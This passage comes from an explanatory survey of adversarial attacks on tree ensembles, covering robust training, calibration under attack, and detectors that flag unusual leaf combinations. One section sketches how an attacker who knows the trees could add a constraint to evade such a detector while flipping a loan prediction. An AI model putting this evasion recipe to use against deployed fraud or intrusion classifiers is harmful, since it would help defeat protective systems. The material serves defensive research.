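| All go left | 5 defaulters, 2 repayers | 1.05 |
| Swap sides | 3 defaulters, 2 repayers | 0.11 |

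The income split's robust score is 0.11. No borrower is close enough to the debt threshold for a small change to cross it, so the debt split's score stays at 1.80 and robust training selects that split. The debt split misclassifies one of the ten borrowers, but a small change could make the income split nearly useless.

Trees that use information gain, an older score for how well a split separates the classes, need a different shortcut. A split gives no information about the class if it sends the same share of each class to the left. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the arrangement of ambiguous rows that brings the two shares closest together.

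These shortcuts can miss the most damaging arrangement. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, object that the lowest of four scores gives no guarantee, and that an attacker can change tactics once the tree has grown further. They illustrate the second problem with seven training rows whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An attacker can push only the row with target 0 across the threshold. The example measures loss by the sum of squared errors:

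| Tree | Leaf values | Loss after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 and 2 | 5.0 |
| Leaf values chosen with the attack in mind | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Right leaf split again | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right leaf split again, with constraints | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3.0 |

The extra split in the third tree raises the loss, even though it is on a feature that the attacker can't change. The algorithm chose the split assuming that the attacker would still push the row to the right, but the attacker now does more damage by leaving the row in the −1.5 leaf. Calzavara and colleagues constrain later splits so that the attack assumed earlier remains the worst one. They also solve for the leaf values and the worst attack together, which is a manageable problem for the usual loss functions.

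### An exact version for one-split trees

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the approximation altogether for ensembles in which each tree has a single split. Grouping the trees by the feature they test turns the score into a sum of separate functions, $F(x) = \sum_k F_k(x_k)$. The budget limits each feature separately, so the worst case also splits up:

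$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,F(x + \delta) = \sum_k \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} y\,F_k(x_k + \delta_k).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, +1 or −1, and the prediction stays correct under every permitted change if the result is positive. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the thresholds that a permitted change can cross and checks the steps between them. This takes a fraction of the computation of the exact program for deeper trees, in which one leaf can depend on several features.

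Training uses the same calculation. When it adds a tree, it tries thresholds just outside the range in which each training row can move, and finds the two leaf values that give the lowest total worst-case loss. If all the thresholds in an interval give the same loss, it uses the midpoint. For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein instead use the conservative bound that adds up each tree's worst reachable leaf.

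They then compared the thresholds in ordinary and robust boosted trees, each four tests deep and trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The ordinary model often split very close to 0 or 1, while nearly all of the robust model's thresholds lay between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1. Thresholds of 0.02 and 0.5 split those pixels identically, so in ordinary training only the few grey pixels affect the choice between them. But raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 moves it past a threshold of 0.02 and not past one of 0.5.

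A model trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images also placed its split thresholds close to 0 or 1. Training on some successful attacks evidently differs from choosing splits for the worst case. Chen and colleagues offer a reason for this in boosting. Each round adds attacks on the current model to the training data, but the trees from earlier rounds, which were not trained on those attacks, remain in the ensemble.

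### What robust training gains and costs

Chen and colleagues used the exact search on their own boosted trees to find the average smallest change to all features that flips a prediction. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Smallest change, ordinary | Smallest change, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
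| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| cod-rna (a benchmark with 8 features) | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The digits gain the most and lose almost nothing, as one would expect of data with a wide empty stretch between black and white. On cod-rna, a modest gain costs 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and on ijcnn1 there is hardly a gain at all. (The slight improvements in accuracy on diabetes and breast cancer amount to two patients each.)

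Andriushchenko and Hein compared the methods at fixed budgets. Each cell gives the ordinary error and then the error after the worst permitted change, for trees four tests deep:

| Data set and budget | Ordinary trees | Chen and colleagues' method | Andriushchenko and Hein's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 0.4% / 89.6% | 0.5% / 6.9% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.7% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
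| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% / 55.2% | 22.1% / 40.3% | 27.3% / 35.7% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 3.4% / 37.6% | 10.2% / 24.2% | 6.9% / 21.3% |

On cod-rna, their method is both more accurate and more robust than Chen and colleagues', so the earlier method lost more accuracy than robustness required.

These comparisons show that threshold splitting alone doesn't explain the fragility. The robust trees still test one feature at a time against a threshold, and their output still jumps, yet choosing different splits reduced the error on digits from 89.6% to 3.8%. This improvement didn't require more context among the features, because exact robust training also reduced the error under attack of one-split ensembles, which can't combine features even along a path, from 99.9% to 9.2% on the same digits.

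Besides moving thresholds, robust training changes which features the trees use and the values in their leaves. Chen and colleagues also sometimes allowed the robust trees to be deeper, with up to six tests instead of four on the digits, for instance. The shift of thresholds towards the middle is the most direct evidence that position matters, but it comes from images, where the safe position is unusually obvious. On diabetes and cod-rna, every method in the table still makes many errors under attack.

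### When no threshold is safe

Some of that remaining error is unavoidable for any model, including a neural network. If two rows with different labels differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ in every feature, the point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so any prediction there is wrong for at least one of them.

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) calls data $r$-separated if any two rows with different labels are at least $2r$ apart in some feature. The paper proves that if the data are $r$-separated and all $d$ features run from −1 to 1, some tree with at most $6d/r$ tests on any path classifies every training row correctly. This tree cuts each feature into intervals about as wide as $r$, and its predictions at the training rows are robust.

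So thresholds on single features don't rule out a robust and accurate tree, at least on the training rows, but the tree may be very large. With ten features and $r = 0.1$, the bound allows paths of 600 tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues also show that some data need huge trees. In their example, every feature is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. The classes are as far apart as they can be, but with 30 features a tree needs a size of more than 100 million to reach 60% accuracy.

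If we make the stronger assumption that a weighted sum of the features separates the classes with some margin, a smaller model is enough. It can be a short scoring list, such as "2 points if aged 75 or over, 4 points if called before". The list's length depends on the margin, not on the number of features. Moshkovitz and colleagues guarantee its robustness by training it on slightly shifted data.

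On most of the data sets that Moshkovitz and colleagues tested, removing fewer than 12% of the rows made the rest $r$-separated with $r$ of at least 0.05. Overlapping classes therefore can't explain why a model fails on most inputs when each input can change by up to 0.05. They could account for a few percentage points of the failure rate, or for much more if larger changes are allowed.

### Thresholds that line up, and features that matter too much

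Robust splitting works on one node at a time, but the prediction for the loan applicant at 50.4 changed because three trees had income thresholds within 500 dollars of one another. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) prevent this by training an ordinary forest, then pruning it until any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the budget apart. A permitted change to income can then cross income thresholds in only one tree.

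Calzavara and colleagues mainly wanted to make ensembles easy to verify. Verification is normally hard because the changes that fool different trees can conflict. When the thresholds are spread out, those changes affect different features and can be added up, so verification takes only polynomial time. They report that the pruned ensembles are also more robust than ordinary ones but lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

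No placement of thresholds helps if an attacker can change a feature by any amount. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) study attackers who can rewrite up to $b$ features completely. An ordinary random forest correctly classified 96% of the emails in a spam collection. Accuracy fell to 58% when the attacker could rewrite one of the 57 features, and to 18% when the attacker could rewrite two.

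Their remedy is to limit how many trees can use any one feature. They randomly split the features into $2b + 1$ groups and train one tree on each group. Changing $b$ features can affect at most $b$ of these trees, which leaves a majority of $b + 1$ unaffected. They repeat this with new random groups and pool all the trees. On the spam data, a forest built with nine groups was 77% accurate when the attacker changed two features, but only 88% accurate on unaltered data.

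The guarantee doesn't make every prediction safe. Even if a change leaves most trees unaffected, some of those trees may already be wrong, and together with the affected trees they may outvote the correct ones. The guarantee also requires enough informative features to distribute among the trees. The ensemble is fragile here because many trees depend on the same few features, and moving the thresholds would not change that.

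### Newer robust learners

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several of these methods and GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2021) on six data sets. GROOT finds the best robust split at a node without searching through the arrangements of ambiguous rows, which makes it fast enough to train whole forests. Gerlach and colleagues tuned every method for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack.

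The largest difference was on payment fraud data. An ordinary forest and a GROOT forest were both 77% accurate, but with an attack budget of 0.00015 the ordinary forest fell to 10% and GROOT only to 76%. On German credit records, the Adult census data and a small wine data set, GROOT did no better under attack than the ordinary forest, which was already fairly robust at the budgets chosen.

The fraud result calls for some caution. Gerlach and colleagues had set each budget so that about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions would fail, but a drop in accuracy from 77% to 10% means that 87% of them failed. They don't explain the discrepancy. They also warn that a model can look robust by predicting the most common class for nearly everyone, because changing the inputs then rarely changes the prediction. The boosted one-split trees may have done this, since they scored 78% both before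 and after the attack, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

Gerlach and colleagues also varied the size of ordinary forests. On the larger or more complex data sets, smaller input changes tended to be enough to change the predictions of forests with deeper trees, while the number of trees made little difference. This fits the account of training above, because each additional test adds a threshold that nobody has checked for nearby rows.

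Most of these methods choose one split at a time and never revisit it, but Demirören's algorithm, RobTree, finds the best possible robust tree with two tests on each path. Across 24 combinations of data set and budget, it averaged 73.3% accuracy under attack on the training rows, compared with 70.9% for GROOT. Always predicting the most common class would have scored about 66%. At this depth, finding the best tree improves accuracy only slightly over a good greedy method. Deeper trees might leave more room for improvement, but Demirören didn't test them.

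There is also evidence that trees with nearly equal accuracy can be vulnerable to different inputs. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examined small trees that are almost as accurate as the best one. It generated inputs that cause the best tree to make wrong predictions, then tested the other trees on them. The trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's were the most robust to these inputs. This supports the idea that training could often have produced a different tree with almost the same accuracy, but an attack aimed at one of those other trees might work just as well.

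Retraining on attacked data, which left thresholds near 0 and 1 in the digit model, has had mixed results since. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked tree ensembles with a random search that keeps any change that increases the model's error. They then added attacked copies equal to a quarter of the training data and retrained. On phishing websites, retraining raised XGBoost's accuracy from 37% to 76%, averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, and barely reduced its accuracy on unaltered inputs. On the same data, a random forest's accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 72%.

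On UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic, the retrained forest was still only 32% accurate at a budget of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3. The tree ensembles that resisted attack in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* faced an attacker who could change only some features. Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker change every feature and didn't require the altered records to be possible, so some of their successful attacks may rely on traffic that couldn't occur on a real network.

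## Why the wrong prediction can be a confident one

A small input change can flip a prediction without making the new one confident. When the loan applicant's income drops from 50.4 to 49.8, the model predicts default with 73% confidence, and the income has to drop to 49.5 before that rises to 94%. The prediction flips once the score passes zero, but the model is confident in it only when the score is well past zero. A lender who sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a loan officer would catch the error at 73% but miss the one at 94%.

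### Forty small steps

Suppose 40 trees in a boosted model test the same feature, which runs from 0 to 1. Their thresholds are 0.5005, 0.5015 and so on up to 0.5395. Each tree contributes −0.1 if the feature is below its threshold and +0.1 if it is above. The other trees don't use this feature, and their outputs add up to +1.

At a feature value of 0.500, the score is $40 \times (-0.1) + 1 = -3$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 5%. Every threshold the input crosses adds 0.2 to the score:

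| Increase in the feature | Thresholds crossed | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 0.016 | 16 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 0.020 | 20 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 0.030 | 30 | +3.0 | 95% |
| 0.040 | 40 | +5.0 | 99% |

No single tree changes its output by more than 0.2, but together the trees move the score by 8. Increasing the input by 0.016 flips the prediction but leaves the probability near 50%, while increasing it by 0.04 raises the probability to 99%. If all 40 thresholds were at the same value, the smallest change that flips the prediction would take the probability straight from 5% to 99%.

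Boosting can easily produce such clusters. Because the algorithm shrinks each new tree's contribution, one tree corrects only part of an error, and almost the same split may still be the best one for the next tree. Changing only one feature, as here, is also realistic, since Cascioli and colleagues found that adversarial examples for tree ensembles tend to alter the same small set of features.

In a random forest of 500 trees, 40 trees can shift the averaged probability by at most 8 percentage points. Raising it from 5% to 99% would require at least 470 trees to change their outputs, even if each went from 0 to 1.

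A jump from 5% to 99% may be correct if the data has a real boundary there, like the university's admission grade. It is an error if altering the input didn't change its true class, but the probability doesn't show this.

### What the probability measures

A random forest gives a high probability when most of the leaves that the input reaches contain mainly one class, and a boosted model does so when the leaf values add up to a large score.

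Leaves tend to give overconfident probabilities. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, trace this to two known problems with single trees. Training favours leaves that contain only one class, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and small leaves give unreliable estimates. If a leaf contains three training borrowers and all three repaid, its estimated probability of repayment is 100%. A common remedy, the Laplace correction, adds one imaginary borrower of each class, which lowers the estimate to 80%.

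Shaker and Hüllermeier use a small invented data set to show how splitting a tree too far can increase error. They measure error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Even predicting the true probabilities would give an expected score of 0.35. A tree with one split gets 0.38, and a tree with no splits gets 0.50. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure gets 0.75, because it predicts only 0% or 100%.

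The usual standard for a trustworthy probability is calibration. A model with two classes is calibrated if, for every probability $p$ that it produces,

$$\Pr\left[\,Y = 1 \mid \hat p(X) = p\,\right] = p,$$

where $X$ is a randomly drawn input, $Y$ its class and $\hat p(X)$ the model's probability for class 1. Of all the applicants to whom a calibrated model gives 93%, 93% repay. This is a statement about a group. If two equally common leaves both predict 25%, and the true rates are 10% in one and 40% in the other, the model is still calibrated. So is a model that gives the home team a 60% chance in every match, provided home teams win 60% of the time.

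Random forests can do well by this standard. On 30 real data sets, Shaker and Hüllermeier compared ordinary forests with forests whose probabilities had been corrected by one of several methods. No method helped consistently, and a forest with well-chosen settings often matched or beat the best of them. The depth of the trees mattered most.

But calibration describes inputs from the same source as the data, and an attacker chooses inputs because the model gets them wrong. Suppose 10,000 ordinary applicants get a repayment probability of 93% and 9,300 of them repay. Then 100 people who will default adjust their applications until they reach the same leaves as the ordinary applicants. The model gives each of them 93% too, but none repays. Even if a bank included them in its calibration check, the overall repayment rate would only fall from 93% to 92%.

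Recalibrating the model wouldn't help. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, two common methods, learn a function that converts the model's score into a better probability. Because that function uses only the score, an ordinary input and an altered one that both score +5 get the same probability.

### Where there are no training rows

A tree's outermost leaves extend without limit, so the loan model gives the same 93% to incomes of 51 thousand and 51 million. Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, point out that forests therefore stay confident arbitrarily far from the training data, and that ordinary recalibration does not fix this. Neural networks built from the common ReLU unit can be worse, because their confidence can keep growing with distance.

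Dey and colleagues argue that a model with no evidence about an input should predict the base rate, meaning each class's share of the population. If 80% of borrowers repay, the model should give an applicant unlike any in the data an 80% chance of repaying.

They discard the regions of the forest that contain no training rows and replace the constant output in each remaining region with a bell curve centred on its rows. For a new input, they use the curve of the nearest region, measuring nearness by the share of trees in which two inputs reach the same leaf. They also add a small constant to every class. Far from the data, this constant outweighs the curves, so the output returns to the base rate. They report well-calibrated probabilities on tables and images, both near the training data and far from it, with accuracy mostly unchanged.

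A prediction that falls back on the base rate can still be confident. If 99% of network connections are harmless, a connection unlike anything in the training data would get a 99% probability of being harmless.

Small changes seldom move an input far outside the data in this sense. But some of the discarded regions lie between training rows, and a small change may be enough to move an input into one of them.

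### Leaf combinations that training never saw

In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) propose that adversarial examples work this way. They counted the leaf combinations an input could reach in small XGBoost models trained on the California housing data, which has eight features and about 20,600 rows. Each tree was at most five tests deep.

| Trees | Possible leaf combinations |
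|---|---|
| 6 | 62,248 |
| 7 | 173,826 |
| 8 | 385,214 |

Even if every row fell into a different combination, about 95% of the combinations in the eight-tree model would contain no rows. Models used in practice often have a hundred trees or more, which makes the share of empty combinations even higher.

Each leaf's value is usually fitted to some training rows, but it may be appropriate only in combination with the leaves those rows reached in the other trees. In boosting, a leaf in tree 30 might hold +0.4 because the first 29 trees scored its rows too low. An altered input can reach the same leaf with a score that is already high, and the model still adds the 0.4. When no training row reached the same combination of leaves, several such corrections can add up to a large score that was never compared with a real outcome during training.

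This explains how an unseen combination could produce a confident error, but it doesn't show that unseen combinations usually do. Ordinary new inputs can also produce unseen combinations, and the prediction may well be right. Devos and colleagues therefore claim, more specifically, that adversarial changes replace many leaves at once and that the resulting combinations are very different from those of the training rows.

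They tested the first part by comparing adversarial changes with random changes of the same size to the same number of features. The adversarial changes generally replaced many more leaves, although the difference was smaller on data with few features. They acknowledge that this result is unsurprising, because a prediction can't flip unless some leaves change. The second part needs a real test.

### Counting the leaves that differ

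To measure how unusual a leaf combination is, Devos and colleagues compare it with those of correctly classified training rows. They use only rows from the class that the model has just predicted. If $l_m(x)$ is the leaf that input $x$ reaches in tree $m$, the distance score is

$$D(x) = \min_{r \in R} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{l_m(x) \neq l_m(r)\},$$

where $M$ is the number of trees and $R$ is the set of comparison rows. The sum counts the trees in which the two inputs reach different leaves, and the minimum picks the closest row.

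Take the loan applicant after the change, with an income of 49.5 and a debt of 18. The model predicts default, and the applicant's leaves in the three trees hold −1.0, −0.8 and −0.9. Suppose the training data contains three borrowers who defaulted, all correctly classified:

| Income and debt | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Leaves that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
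| 45 and 11 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 | 1 |
| 60 and 35 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 3 |

The score is 1, the smallest number in the last column. A model that uses the score to detect attacks would flag the applicant and abstain if its limit were below 1.

The comparison works best when an attacker has changed only a few features. Trees that don't test those features still send the input to the leaves of its original class, so the input looks unusual among rows of the predicted class. But if the data also included a defaulter with an income of 35 and a debt of 15, the score would be 0, because that borrower reaches the same three leaves. The detector wouldn't flag the input, even though the prediction could still be wrong with 94% confidence.

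### How confident the errors were

Devos and colleagues tested the score on eight data sets with three kinds of ensemble: XGBoost, ordinary random forests and GROOT's robustly trained forests. For each model they took 500 correctly classified test inputs and made three altered copies of each. The first copy used the smallest change that flips the prediction. For the other two, they searched for a wrong prediction among changes no larger than a set limit, which was twice the median of those smallest changes for one copy and five times the median for the other.

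They also measured how uncertain the models were, using a quantity called ambiguity:

$$A(x) = 1 - |2p(x) - 1|.$$

It is 1 when the probability is one half and 0 when the model is certain. Confidence is $1 - A/2$, so the averages for the phoneme data, a set of speech sounds with five features, convert as follows:

| Inputs | Mean ambiguity | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.017 | 99.2% |
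| Smallest change that flips the prediction | 0.68 | 66% |
| Up to five times the median smallest change | 0.008 | 99.6% |

The models were more confident about the most heavily altered inputs, which they got wrong, than about ordinary ones. A system that sent the least certain inputs to a person would therefore send ordinary inputs before the heavily altered ones.

The phoneme data weaken this example in two ways. None of the three kinds of ensemble was more than 88% accurate on the data, so an average confidence of 99% was far too high before anyone altered an input. For XGBoost, the median smallest change was 0.032 of a feature's range. Five times that is 0.16, and after a change that large to a speech sound, the original label may no longer be right.

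On other data, five times the median is still tiny, at about 0.007 of the range for web spam and 0.01 for a collection of emails. For pictures of clothing it is 0.08, and the changed pixels are hard to see. Devos and colleagues show examples of these altered pictures that XGBoost misclassified with very high confidence. The examples are stronger evidence that a small change can produce a confident error, but they are a few selected images rather than an average.

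### Can the distance score find them?

The published version of the study, *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues), replaced two of the data sets and used four different attacks. Two of the attacks look for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the resulting wrong prediction usually has low confidence. The third searches within a fixed budget for the most confident wrong prediction. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that move the output towards the wrong class, which also tends to produce a high-confidence prediction.

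They compared the distance score with ambiguity, the local outlier factor, the isolation forest and ML-LOO. The local outlier factor and the isolation forest are general anomaly detectors. The first flags inputs in unusually sparse neighbourhoods, and the second flags inputs that random splits quickly separate from the rest. ML-LOO, which comes from work on neural networks, sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the effects on the prediction vary.

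The table shows how well each score separated altered inputs from ordinary ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve and averaged over the data sets. This area is the chance that a random altered input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Low-confidence attacks: XGBoost / forest / GROOT | High-confidence attacks: XGBoost / forest / GROOT |
|---|---|---|
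| Distance in leaves | 0.94 / 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.63 / 0.76 / 0.70 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.78 / 0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.63 / 0.77 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 / 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.45 / 0.43 |

If an attacker stops as soon as the prediction flips, looking for unsure predictions (ambiguity) works slightly better than counting leaves (the distance score). Against high-confidence attacks, ambiguity drops to 0.63 for XGBoost, while the distance score stays at 0.97.

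The two anomaly detectors, which use only the feature values, did little better than guessing against low-confidence attacks on XGBoost. The altered inputs had feature values that looked ordinary, but they reached unusual combinations of leaves, as the hypothesis predicts. The distance score uses only the ensemble's own leaves and the training rows. So the trees already contain information that could expose many of these inputs, but the model loses it when it adds the leaf values into one score.

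The case is weaker for robustly trained forests. Flipping their predictions takes larger input changes, and Devos and colleagues note that some of the altered inputs then become outliers in the ordinary sense. On the high-confidence attacks, the local outlier factor reached 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the distance score. On the forest cover data, the local outlier factor averaged 0.84 over all four attacks and the distance score averaged 0.85.

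Devos and colleagues also prove that inputs with unlikely leaf combinations have higher distance scores on average than other inputs. This theorem applies to adversarial examples only if we assume they have such combinations, so the independent support for the hypothesis comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

### False alarms and faster detectors

The area under the curve compares altered and ordinary inputs in pairs, so it doesn't account for how common attacks are, which affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one input in a thousand is altered, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit may be difficult in practice, and that acceptable performance depends on the use.

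Searching all the comparison rows took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input in most of the published tests, and a random tenth of the rows worked almost as well as the full set. The search may still be too slow for a car, whose internal network can carry almost 9,000 messages a second. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani replaced the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained it on the leaf combinations of correctly classified rows and flagged any combination that it reproduced badly.

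On recorded traffic from two cars, the original search and the autoencoder both separated altered messages from ordinary ones almost perfectly. This supports the leaf-combination hypothesis outside the original benchmarks, but the data were unusually easy. The tree ensembles' error rate on the unaltered traffic was zero to three decimal places, so ordinary messages probably had very typical leaf combinations. The search took 6 to 32 milliseconds per message, and the autoencoder took less than 0.08 milliseconds.

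In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use a verification tool to find, in advance, the regions around known rows where a permitted change flips the prediction. They then flag new inputs that fall in or near those regions. They report detection performance of at least 98% in four case studies. The method doesn't depend on the altered input having an unusual leaf combination, so its success provides little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

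### Attackers who know about the detector

All the attacks tested against the distance score and the autoencoder aimed to fool the classifier, and none also tried to keep the distance score low. In the car study, the attacker trained a substitute for the tree ensemble and attacked that, without taking the detector into account. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani discuss attackers who could tamper with the comparison rows but didn't test such an attack.

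An attacker who knows the trees and the comparison rows could target both with the exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues developed. That program already has a variable $l_i$ for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches it. To keep the distance score at $s$ or below, the attacker picks a comparison row $r$ from the wrong class and adds one condition:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{leaves of } r} l_i \ge M - s.$$

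The altered input must then share at least $M - s$ of its $M$ leaves with that row. Repeating the search for every comparison row and keeping the smallest result gives the smallest change that fools both the classifier and the detector. This could take a very long time on a large model, but an attacker could try only the rows closest to the input.

The extra condition can't reduce the smallest change needed, and might increase it greatly. With $s = 0$, the altered input must enter a region that already contains a correctly classified row of the wrong class. If the classes are far apart, that could require a change too large to go unnoticed, and the detector would be an obstacle. But for the loan applicant, one past defaulter with an income of 35 and a debt of 15 is enough for a 900-dollar drop to pass the detector, with the model 94% confident in the wrong answer.

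## Whether tree ensembles ignore relations among features

A tree ensemble adds up leaf values whether or not those leaves normally occur together. This seems to support the claim that trees lack context, but "context" can mean three things. It can mean relations among the features of one input, such as that monthly income should be a twelfth of yearly income. It can also mean labelled examples supplied with the input, such as past borrowers with known outcomes, or what the feature names mean, such as that "debt" is money owed.

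A trained tree ensemble stores thresholds and leaf values but no labelled examples. It also doesn't use the meaning of names, so renaming every column would leave its predictions unchanged. Language models do use the names. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) had four language models classify rows from six recent data sets without any training examples. Hiding the feature and class names lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

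It is harder to say whether trees also ignore relations among features. Three properties of standard tree ensembles suggest that they do. Each node tests one feature, which is why leaves are boxes and class boundaries form steps, as *Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests* (2024) describes. Training scores one split at a time, so it may overlook two features that matter only together. And nothing in the model checks whether the whole input is possible. However, a path through a tree still combines several features.

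### A relation that no first split reveals

Suppose a bank has records of 100 card payments, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the card's home country differs from the country of purchase:

| | Purchase in country A | Purchase in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Card from country A | 25 honest | 25 fraudulent |
| Card from country B | 25 fraudulent | 25 honest |

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) relation, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Splitting on either the card's country or the country of purchase leaves 25 legitimate and 25 fraudulent payments on each side. The slopes XGBoost adds up on each side then cancel out, so both splits score 0.

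But once the tree has split on the card's country, the other feature separates the classes perfectly. Among cards from country A, with the same settings as in the earlier borrower example ($\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0$), the second split scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{12.5^2}{7.25} + \tfrac{12.5^2}{7.25}\right) = 21.6.$$

A tree two tests deep can therefore represent the relation without error, but an ensemble of one-split trees can't, however many trees it has. Its score is a sum $F_1(x_1) + F_2(x_2)$, so the scores of the two honest combinations add up to the same total as those of the two fraudulent ones. Classifying all four combinations correctly would require a negative total for the honest pair and a positive total for the fraudulent pair.

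With only two features, a tree will probably learn the relation anyway, because real counts are rarely exactly equal and a chance imbalance is enough to produce a first split. Irrelevant features make this much harder. A path that makes ten tests on features picked at random from 1,000 includes at least one of the two relevant features only 2% of the time.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves this for independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. When the target is an exclusive-or of two features, both random forests and single trees grown one split at a time keep a substantial error unless the number of training rows grows exponentially with the number of features. Each of the two features looks useless until the tree has split on the other, so the tree picks one of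 them first only by luck.

The theorem also shows which relations trees can find. Suppose each feature is coded as −1 or +1 and the target is written as a sum of products of features. Greedy training nearly always succeeds if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The target $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ meets this condition, and the separate effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ lead the tree to the three-way product. The exclusive-or, $x_1x_2$, does not meet it because it adds two new features at once. Even when the condition is met, training may fail if an effect is weak. If $x_1$ has a small weight $\alpha$ in the first target, the number of rows needed grows at least like $1/\alpha^2$, up to the exponential limit.

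A tree can represent the exclusive-or, but searching for the best tree is computationally infeasible. Tan and colleagues prove that the tree with the best overall fit would need a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Some neural networks have the same limit as greedy trees, while others, trained differently, learn the exclusive-or from a number of rows roughly proportional to the number of features. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are unlikely to have uniform yes-or-no features. In real fraud data, a purchase abroad probably raises the risk on its own, which would give greedy training a signal to split on.

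Trees can use a relation among features when it helps predict the label, and they usually find it if at least one of those features is informative on its own.

### Relations that say nothing about the label

If a network connection carries 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, its average packet size is 500 bytes. Changing the recorded average to 900 without changing the totals creates a record that no connection could produce. A tree that tests "average ≤ 700" still sends this record to a different leaf, and no other node checks whether the average matches the totals. Rajhans and Khawarev give a related example from their own network data, where the ratio of bytes to packets can't exceed the largest physical packet size.

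Training gives the model no reason to notice. It minimises a total of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(F(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one row. If every row is a real connection, then two models that agree on all possible connections have the same total, even if they give opposite answers for the record with the 900-byte average. The training data therefore leave the answer for impossible records open, and the structure of the model settles it.

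The same argument applies to neural networks, although they can combine all the features at every layer. This is consistent with the intrusion-detection study *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, in which forcing altered records to obey eight known identities hardly changed the results for either trees or networks.

What label training omits is easiest to see in probabilities. The joint probability of an input and its label is

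$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x).$$

A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the input. Its output does not include $p(x)$, which measures how common the input itself is.

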